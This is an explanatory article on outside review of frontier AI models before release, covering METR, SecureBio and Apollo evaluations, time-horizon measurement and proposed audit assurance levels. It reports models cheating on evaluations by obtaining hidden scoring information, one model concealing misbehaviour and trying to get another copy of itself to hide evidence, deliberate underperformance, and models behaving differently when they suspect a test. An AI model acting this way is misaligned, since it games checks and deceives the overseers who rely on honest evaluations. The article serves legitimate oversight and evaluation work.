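# Outside review of frontier AI systems before release, and the tracking of their flaws

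## What outside review and flaw tracking involve

Outside review of frontier AI is the examination of a developer's models, or of its evidence that they are safe, by people the developer does not employ. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence when it is built. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. Reviews include short tests in the weeks before a release, long readings of internal documents, and investigations after something has gone wrong. In flaw tracking, someone finds and reports a way in which a system misbehaves, and the developer then has to reproduce the problem, fix it and check that the fix holds. Both practices are new. OpenAI says it began giving outsiders early access to its models with the launch of GPT-4 in 2023.

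### From training to release

A hypothetical company begins training a model in January and periodically saves copies of it, called checkpoints. By March, one checkpoint writes and programs well, and the company starts training it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In April, the company's own engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments, which is called internal deployment. In June, the company gives a few outside testers temporary access to a late checkpoint. In July, it releases the model to customers with a system card, a document describing the company's tests and the risks it found. After that, it keeps changing the model, the software around it, or both.

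Outsiders could test a model at any of these points, but most outside testing has happened at the June stage of this calendar. In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the nonprofit evaluator METR compared this practice with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful model can do harm before it has any buyers. A thief can copy its weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), an employee can misuse it, or an AI agent working inside the company can pursue a goal that nobody gave it. The company can stop customers from misusing the model by withdrawing it, and stop staff by switching it off internally, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR therefore asked developers to test, at a minimum, before staff use a model widely,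 which in the imaginary case means March. It also wanted to keep the later tests, which it thought were probably necessary but insufficient.

What outsiders can examine also changes over these months. In March, they could measure a checkpoint's abilities and compare them with the company's forecast. In April, the model's surroundings matter as much as the model itself: who may use it, what it can reach on the company's network, and which monitors are in place. In June, the model is close to the one customers will get, so tests of its safeguards are most informative then. From July, outsiders can test the model without the company's permission. METR, for example, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in June 2025 without the companies' involvement. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies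 frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

### Kinds of review

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give the model questions or tasks, such as those in the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, and score the results. Safeguards interfere with this measurement, because a model that declines to discuss viruses reveals little about what it knows. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside testers of biological and hacking skills therefore worked with versions with and without safety measures. For GPT-5, the company also asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request. The specialists scored how much the model would help a motivated novice.

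Closely related tests look at what a model tends to do unasked, such as deceiving its user. For these, some testers read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. They look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on something it has recognised as a test. That problem may be getting worse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that, even without sandbagging, it is very hard to generalise results much beyond the specific settings of the test.

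Red teaming tests whether someone can make the safeguards fail. The testers act as attackers would, and they need the model with its protections switched on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this as a separate skill from measuring capability. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), such tests show that training a model to behave well often changes only surface behavior and leaves harmful abilities accessible. A successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed one shows only that these testers did not find one with the skill and time they had. Red teaming can also target systems other than models. In March 2026, METR published the results of red-teaming the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company.

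Brundage and colleagues divide an audit into verification, which checks whether a particular claim by the company is true (for example, how much computing power went into training), and evaluation of the company's systems and practices against a standard. Both depend on information the public cannot see, and both cover the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. Much of the work is reading and reasoning, such as checking whether the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

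OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, involved a small outside review. Before the release, OpenAI retrained the model for harmful purposes to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few outside organizations had the equipment to repeat this, so over several weeks OpenAI showed reviewers its methods and results, changed the procedure on their advice, and published its reasons when it rejected a recommendation. This was a review of method, much narrower than an audit. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist in December 2025, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as an early example at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

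An incident investigation is an attempt to establish what happened and why. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy, and a hazard as conditions that might lead to an incident. Investigators work mostly from records, such as logs and the agents' written reasoning, so they depend on what the company kept and is willing to hand over. METR published an investigation of this kind in August 2026, after agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

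### Who does the work

Five private organisations and two government bodies carry out much of the reviewing:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and how much they could speed up AI research.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and offers businesses a product that monitors AI agents.
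- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds open tools for understanding and testing AI systems.
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, is a government body; in November 2024, under its earlier name of AI Safety Institute, it announced a joint pre-release evaluation with its American counterpart of a Claude model from Anthropic.
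- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

The American centre has since changed its name, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The new name matches President Trump's order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. The centre still does the same kind of testing.

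### Why companies let outsiders in, and why they hesitate

Developers test their own models at length and know them better than any outsider does. One argument for outside review is that this closeness can impair their judgement. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to silence their own doubts. They also point to incentives, because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to sell it, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early.

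Outsiders also bring other methods. A specialist in computer security may notice that a company's hacking exercises measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. The Frontier Model Forum argues that confidence in a company's conclusion rises when an independent method leads to the same one. Outside review also affects whether people believe the results. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), thinks AI companies should not grade their own homework.

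Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers then fixed them. These cases show that outsiders can catch problems a company missed, but not how many problems both missed. Outside reviewers also sometimes have ties to the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but NPR reports that it has disclosed a reason to stay on good terms with companies: it works with their unreleased models and uses their products for free. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the findings.

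Companies also have reasonable grounds to hesitate. To repeat a test exactly, an outsider may need prompts, infrastructure and technical details that competitors would like to have, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends handing over only the minimum necessary. Sharing also creates security risks, because a model stripped of its refusals is dangerous if malicious people obtain it, and a full description of the safeguards would help anyone trying to defeat them. Review also takes staff time and computing power, and it can delay a release. A developer that accepts the delay alone may fall behind its rivals, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want most of the industry to take part.

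The evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret. If a developer sees them, they can end up in training data, and later scores then mean little. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI and Google DeepMind have run a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

### How a flaw in a model differs from a software bug

An engineer can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting particular lines of code. Flaws in AI systems are a broader category, which Longpre and colleagues define as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a written or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Suppose a chatbot, asked in Portuguese about chest pain, advises the user to wait until morning in three attempts out of ten. No line of code contains the mistake. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter,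 but must then repeat the question many times to see whether the rate has fallen, and check that the change has not made other answers worse. The advice may appear in one version of the model but not the next, or on the developer's website but not in another company's product built on the same model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they therefore need to know the model, the version, the means of access and the user's location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. A rival's chatbot may give the same bad advice, which complicates coordinated disclosure, the practice of privately warning those affected before publishing a flaw. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software flaw reporting.

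### Four questions to ask of any review

Outside reviews vary widely in what access the reviewer had, how much time the review took, who decided what the reviewer could publish, and what followed from a bad finding. A headline such as "independently tested" omits all of these details.

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. A few had early versions, and fewer still could read a model's chain of thought or internal documents. Without such access, even a careful evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model concealed an ability.

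Outside evaluators often have very little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for an assessment of OpenAI's Astra model, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment.

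Whether assessors can publish their findings usually depends on a contract, and outsiders rarely see the terms. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements, which treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI describes this step as a check for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing. It has approved critical work before, including METR's report on GPT-5. Still, an assessor who finds a problem in an early checkpoint is less free to discuss it than a customer who finds the same problem after release.

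When a review finds a problem, the developer may fix it, disclose it, postpone the release or go ahead regardless. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticizes the whole practice, arguing that evaluations make sense only where regulations require both independent audits and action after worrying results, that no such regulations exist, and that testing draws effort away from getting them passed. The point about missing audit requirements has lost some force, because Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that, MINT Research reports, will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. But a duty to commission an audit is weaker than a duty to act on its results, and the essay objects most to developers' freedom to choose their response.

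## GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5: tests in the weeks before release

METR's published evaluations begin with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports, the latest on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer, and the other three cover Chinese models that METR tested on its own.

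### The steps of an evaluation

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model that OpenAI released in November 2025, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It studied two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire the resources to run independently of people and avoid shutdown. It left out biological weapons, other misuse and persuasion. METR had also examined whether GPT-5 could sabotage its own developer's work, but it dropped that question for this model because a convincing answer might need much closer collaboration with OpenAI.

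The developer then gives the evaluator access to one or more checkpoints, usually through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model. The checkpoints can change during testing. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, access to that version's reasoning on 5 November, and a newer checkpoint on 7 November. It learned on 11 November that the newer checkpoint was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected all the results in its report after the 12 November notice, except those it labels as coming from the early version.

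Meanwhile, the evaluator asks the developer about things the evaluator cannot measure. METR sent OpenAI a checklist on 5 November and received answers to the most critical parts five days later. OpenAI stated that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to drastically improve performance. Statements like these, in which a developer vouches for facts the reviewer cannot establish alone, are attestations. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements and assumed they were true in reaching its conclusions.

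For its main measurement, METR gives each model the same kinds of task so that it can compare models. It used 170 tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, mostly in software and AI research, each with an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. A model that solves nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and hardly any ten-hour tasks has a time horizon of about two hours. The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

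The score also depends on elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. A model that acts over many steps needs a harness, software that gives it tools, keeps track of what it has done and lets it try again. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, its highest limit until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried Codex, OpenAI's own harness for programming. With Codex, the estimated time horizon was below one hour, though METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks.

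METR also checked for cheating, in which a model gets credit without doing the work, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. It had GPT-5 read 385 runs and flag suspicious ones. GPT-5 flagged 27, and METR's staff judged that 14 were real cheating. Counting those 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon by about an hour, from roughly 3 hours 48 minutes. Faulty tasks can make the estimate too low. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the model lacked, and excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

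METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November and published the final version on 19 November. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. According to METR, both sides informally understood the review to be a check for confidential material, and METR did not change any conclusions or soften any wording because of it.

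### GPT-5 in July and August 2025

The blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published access times for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, then spot-checked the results. According to miclchen, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI's system card also gives the length of METR's work as three weeks.

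Lucas Sato of METR confirmed the date of the interim report and listed the confidential material METR had removed from the public version. The redactions covered details and wording of the checklist of attestations, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context around the interim report. He wrote that none of these removals affected the conclusions or tone.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive on its own outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold for a model that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3.

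The time horizon alone could not support all of this, because a model that deliberately underperformed would also get a low score. METR therefore used another AI model to check the reasoning in 789 runs, and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. METR was also confident that GPT-5's failure to ever solve at least seven of the tasks reflected real limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes its confidence that the results were not misleading partly to OpenAI's attestations. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, similarly said that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models.

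Other outsiders tested GPT-5 for different dangers. OpenAI reports that more than 400 external testers and experts did over 5,000 hours of work. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave the model hacking challenges, and it solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

In one case the testing clearly changed the product. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI lists 10 of them as notable. The company updated its protections before the release and planned further work on other risks the groups had identified.

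METR's findings could not have worked in the same way, because internal use and theft can cause harm before any release. METR notes that if it had found a serious risk of this kind, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. To address this, it also tries to judge in advance whether the next models will be safe. In November 2025 it projected that OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, if progress stayed on trend. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released within that period, had a time horizon of about 6 hours after METR removed successes that came from cheating. The projection held, but METR had warned that a breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend.

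### Time given for later models

| Model | Outside evaluator | Period documented | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July to 1 August 2025 (first checkpoint to preliminary results) | 17 | miclchen; OpenAI gives three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 to 14 November 2025 (first checkpoint to preliminary report) | 9 | METR, which calls it two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April 2026 (access) | 6 | SecureBio |
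| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Report of 26 June 2026 lists the kinds of access but no duration | – | METR (2026) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Report dated 22 September 2026; METR's list gives no duration | – | METR |

The weekday counts include the first and last days and ignore public holidays. Figures like these can conflict between sources. For o3, miclchen found 15 days in OpenAI's system card and three weeks in METR's report.

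Anthropic had used METR's tests before Claude Opus 5.5. It wrote that METR's testing of Mythos 5, and later of Mythos 5.1, agreed with its own findings on how far the models could automate or speed up AI research. METR lists no separate report on either model. Readers of such statements learn that the two organizations agreed, but not how METR tested the models or how confident it was.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

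SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for eight days, including a weekend. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block biological content for API users, but both checkpoints were still trained to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio ran written tests and practical computer tasks, and three of its biologists spent a total of about 22 hours talking with the models.

The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. This was the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, and higher than that of any human expert who had taken the test. GPT-5 had scored about 41% the year before. The later checkpoint refused none of the questions, so its score is a fairly direct measure of its knowledge.

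Refusals made the results of the practical tasks much harder to interpret. In a protein-design exercise, the model declined most attempts at many of the tasks, which left too few usable answers for firm conclusions. It also refused inconsistently, as some responses began by declining but then gave part of the solution.

SecureBio had no systematic results on whether a determined user could defeat the safeguards. It could not fairly compare GPT-5.5's refusal rate with GPT-5.4's, because the GPT-5.4 rate included the effect of filters that OpenAI had turned off for GPT-5.5. It concluded that the models might help experts with sophisticated planning, and called this a critical biosecurity consideration. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

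### GPT-5.6 Sol and the counting of cheating

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without its usual restrictions, the model's unedited chain of thought, a guide to using the Codex harness, and updated answers to METR's questions. METR still could not produce a reliable time horizon. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about how METR would score the task, or code that set out the expected answer.

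METR had to decide how to count these runs, and the choice changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show, but counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The curve was therefore poorly constrained, and the upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

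The same choice had mattered much less for earlier models. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 2 for GPT-5.4, compared with at least 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The factor grew partly because cheating became more frequent, and partly because METR has very few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, so a few disputed runs can decide the result. METR considers 270 hours far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure, and it did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement.

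The evaluation was still of some use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.6 Sol. METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" level for self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks. METR based these judgements largely on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Because METR's own measurement was inconclusive, its agreement with OpenAI adds less of the confidence that the Frontier Model Forum expects independent methods to provide.

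The decision-maker could not treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit on the model's abilities, or use any of the three figures to measure its improvement over GPT-5.4. The evaluation also did not establish that the model's aims were safe, because METR had concentrated on ability.

METR learned about the model's conduct from its own tests and from incidents inside OpenAI that the company described to it. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and in at least one incident it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such open misconduct, since this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR acknowledges, however, that if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have become safer or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot determine which, because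 that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Its reviews of models used inside companies are an attempt to get closer to that access.

### What OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose

A month before METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI published its recommendations for outside evaluators in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). OpenAI starts with the problem that a score depends on the harness, the budget and the scoring as well as on the model. In one set of hacking exercises by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and results were still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe such a score as performance at that budget, because the model might do better with a larger one.

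Subject to security and confidentiality, OpenAI wants standards for outside evaluation to require these details:

- the claim under test, which may be a comparison between systems, an estimate of the most a system can do, or a judgement about its safeguards
- enough about the tasks for readers to understand which skills or failures they measure
- the model, its reasoning setting, and the tools, harness and safeguards around it
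- the budget, including the number of attempts, the time and cost of the runs and, where relevant, the expected cost of each success
- how the evaluator drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- how the evaluator looked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested, and how confirmed cases affected the score

The harness an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. To compare two models, an evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. To estimate the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, even if it suits only that model. A test of safeguards should match the attacker in question, so simple prompts are not enough to support a claim that experts cannot get past the safeguards.

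OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least a baseline with Codex, since users are likely to rely on it. METR got much better performance from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its own harness than with Codex, which is a reason to treat the Codex baseline only as a minimum.

The disclosure list covers the measurement well, but it omits how many days the evaluator had, what the contract allowed the company to block, and who approved the text. A report could meet every item and still leave a reader unable to judge the evaluator's independence. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, which METR expects to be the greatest difficulty as models improve.

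### Objections and the developers' replies

Critics object that the tests are too short. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. All three periods with known dates in the table are shorter than that, and the one for GPT-5.5 is less than a third as long. An evaluator with ready-made tasks can do a good deal in a week but has little time to investigate unexpected results. Apollo Research received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026, and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop.

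Anthropic gave evaluators less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it described as "fairly short notice", according to miclchen. OpenAI's attestations save an evaluator some time, since METR can ask whether the company trained a model to hide its reasoning instead of running experiments to find out, but METR then has to rely on the company's word rather than on evidence.

Another objection is that a test run only with safeguards on, or only with them off, is incomplete. OpenAI has responded by giving evaluators both versions, as it did for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asking them to report how many results were affected by refusals. This works if evaluators have time to test both. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 is strong evidence about the model's knowledge but much weaker evidence about the safeguards in place for customers.

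Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because giving testers more time and more model versions may not help. GPT-5 once correctly identified the exact METR task it was working on, and it sometimes changed its approach according to the kind of test it thought it was in. Apollo found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs, half the rate for o3. But the model often reasoned about the purpose of the test, so Apollo could not easily tell whether it was more honest or was behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

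Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is evidence against deliberate underperformance. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples.

OpenAI responds by letting evaluators read the model's reasoning, which METR and Apollo have done since GPT-5. This helped in both of Apollo's tests, because the answers alone would have been too reassuring. But it depends on the model writing down that it suspects a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when it does not say so. METR thinks robustly faking the GPT-5 results undetected would have been well beyond models of that time,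 but it admits its tests included no rigorous countermeasures against a more capable model.

These outside evaluators cannot stop a release. OpenAI can also block parts of METR's text, so METR might be unable to warn the public about a danger it learned of in confidence. METR reports no such interference in its evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tells readers not to treat them as robust formal oversight. It supports the arrangement as a way to work out how outside evaluation should be done before evaluators are given a formal oversight role, which would add friction.

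## The January 2026 proposal for audits of AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that would examine the whole company and, in their most demanding form, run continuously. An evaluator who spends two weeks with one model learns little about the company that built it. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that already test models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could benefit from the demand for audits that the proposal is meant to create. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

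The proposal borrows from industries that already use outside checks. Some of these checks became compulsory only after people had died. Drug companies, for example, did not have to seek approval before selling new medicines until after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. Aviation leaders, by contrast, supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Brundage and colleagues make a similar commercial case for AI. A hospital that cannot judge a model for itself could rely on an auditor's report, and an insurer could use the same report to set a price.

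### What the auditors would examine

A true finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. Auditors may find that a company's public chatbot is safe while its researchers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions, or the company may give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once other software lets it take many steps on its own. The chatbot's website may be secure while the model's weights sit on poorly protected servers. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors. They also report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

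Auditors would therefore examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its decision-making together. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for much of its computing power may have trained a model the auditors have not seen. Decision-making includes who can approve a release, what pressures they are under, and whether staff follow the written rules.

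The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. The proposal compares this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every entry that involved frontier AI and caused serious harm. The proposal leaves out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people hand more of their thinking to machines.

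Under the January proposal, auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, and could widen an inquiry if they found something unexpected. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more modest role for outsiders, in which third-party assessments can, where appropriate, support a company's own assessments of its models' capabilities and safeguards.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. It is not a safety grade, so an audit at a high level could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

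| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, its chain of thought, and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
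| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, training data, and any decision or process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

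Suppose a company claims that its new model does not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. At AAL-1, a small team might spend three weeks questioning the model and a version of it trained to answer any request. The team could report that it found no evidence of meaningful help in that time. The team would have to accept the company's account of how it trained the model, and a more skilful tester might still draw out knowledge that the team missed.

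At AAL-2, auditors would spend months on the same claim. They would repeat some of the company's biology tests, look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, and check that customers were using the same model the auditors had tested. They would also read the records of the release decision and interview the people who made it. They could then say that the company had run those tests as described and had followed its rule for releasing the model. But they could not rule out that the company had hidden a second version of the model that did not refuse requests.

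At AAL-3, auditors could search for that version, because they would have access to every model and could compare the company's training runs with the computing power it used. Their conclusion could cover all the company's models. A company determined to deceive them might still have compromised the monitoring. At AAL-4, several independent teams would test the monitoring itself, inspect hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to anyone who revealed hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might eventually need this much assurance to verify an agreement on AI safety.

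None of the assurance levels defines "meaningfully help." If a company's evidence is its model's scores on written virology questions, auditors can confirm with near certainty that the company reported the scores honestly and still not know how well a novice using the model would do in a laboratory.

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps those that built a system no more than three months behind the state of the art during the past year. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. They gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon. The main technical obstacle at these two higher levels is completeness, since an auditor has to know that the company's documents are accurate and that none is missing.

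### Keeping conclusions current and publishing them

Companies change some things much faster than others, so Brundage and colleagues would vary how often auditors check each one. Auditors would examine safety culture, security and the rules for release once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor for faster changes, such as a loosened filter or a shift in the model's answers, and alert the auditors.

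Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings. If the company materially changed one of them, the certificate would drop to a lower level or carry a warning until auditors had looked again. In the biology example, a company that relaxed its filter on virology questions could lose its certificate the same day. But nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system counts as material. AI auditors have no equivalent of the monetary thresholds that financial auditors can use.

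The auditors' report would give the audit's scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning, any reservations, and recommended fixes. The company could correct factual errors and dispute draft findings, and the auditors would keep a record of its responses. The company's board and senior executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditors that it was fair.

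An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes about redactions. This would be a large change from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in which OpenAI had to approve the text. If a company refused access without good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do.

### How much access an evaluator needs

The AALs describe confidence in a conclusion, usually about a company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the same month, describes the access an evaluator of a single model should receive, which it divides into model access, information about the model, and time.

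With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train it further on new material. White-box access opens up everything, including the model's activations, which are the numbers that pass through it as it works. The authors combine these with information and time in three Access Levels, each of which includes what the level below it provides:

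| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with earlier checkpoints, versions without refusals, and the ability to switch filters on and off | Instructions built into the product, topics left out of the training data, a description of the safeguards, and the company's statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | A detailed account of the company's test methods and the settings of the released system | At least 20 business days |
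| AL3 | White-box, including full access to the filters | Contents of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues link these levels to three standards of access in the European Union's code of practice, and treat AL1 as current best practice. But AL1 provides 20 business days of access, which is more than METR had with GPT-5 or SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

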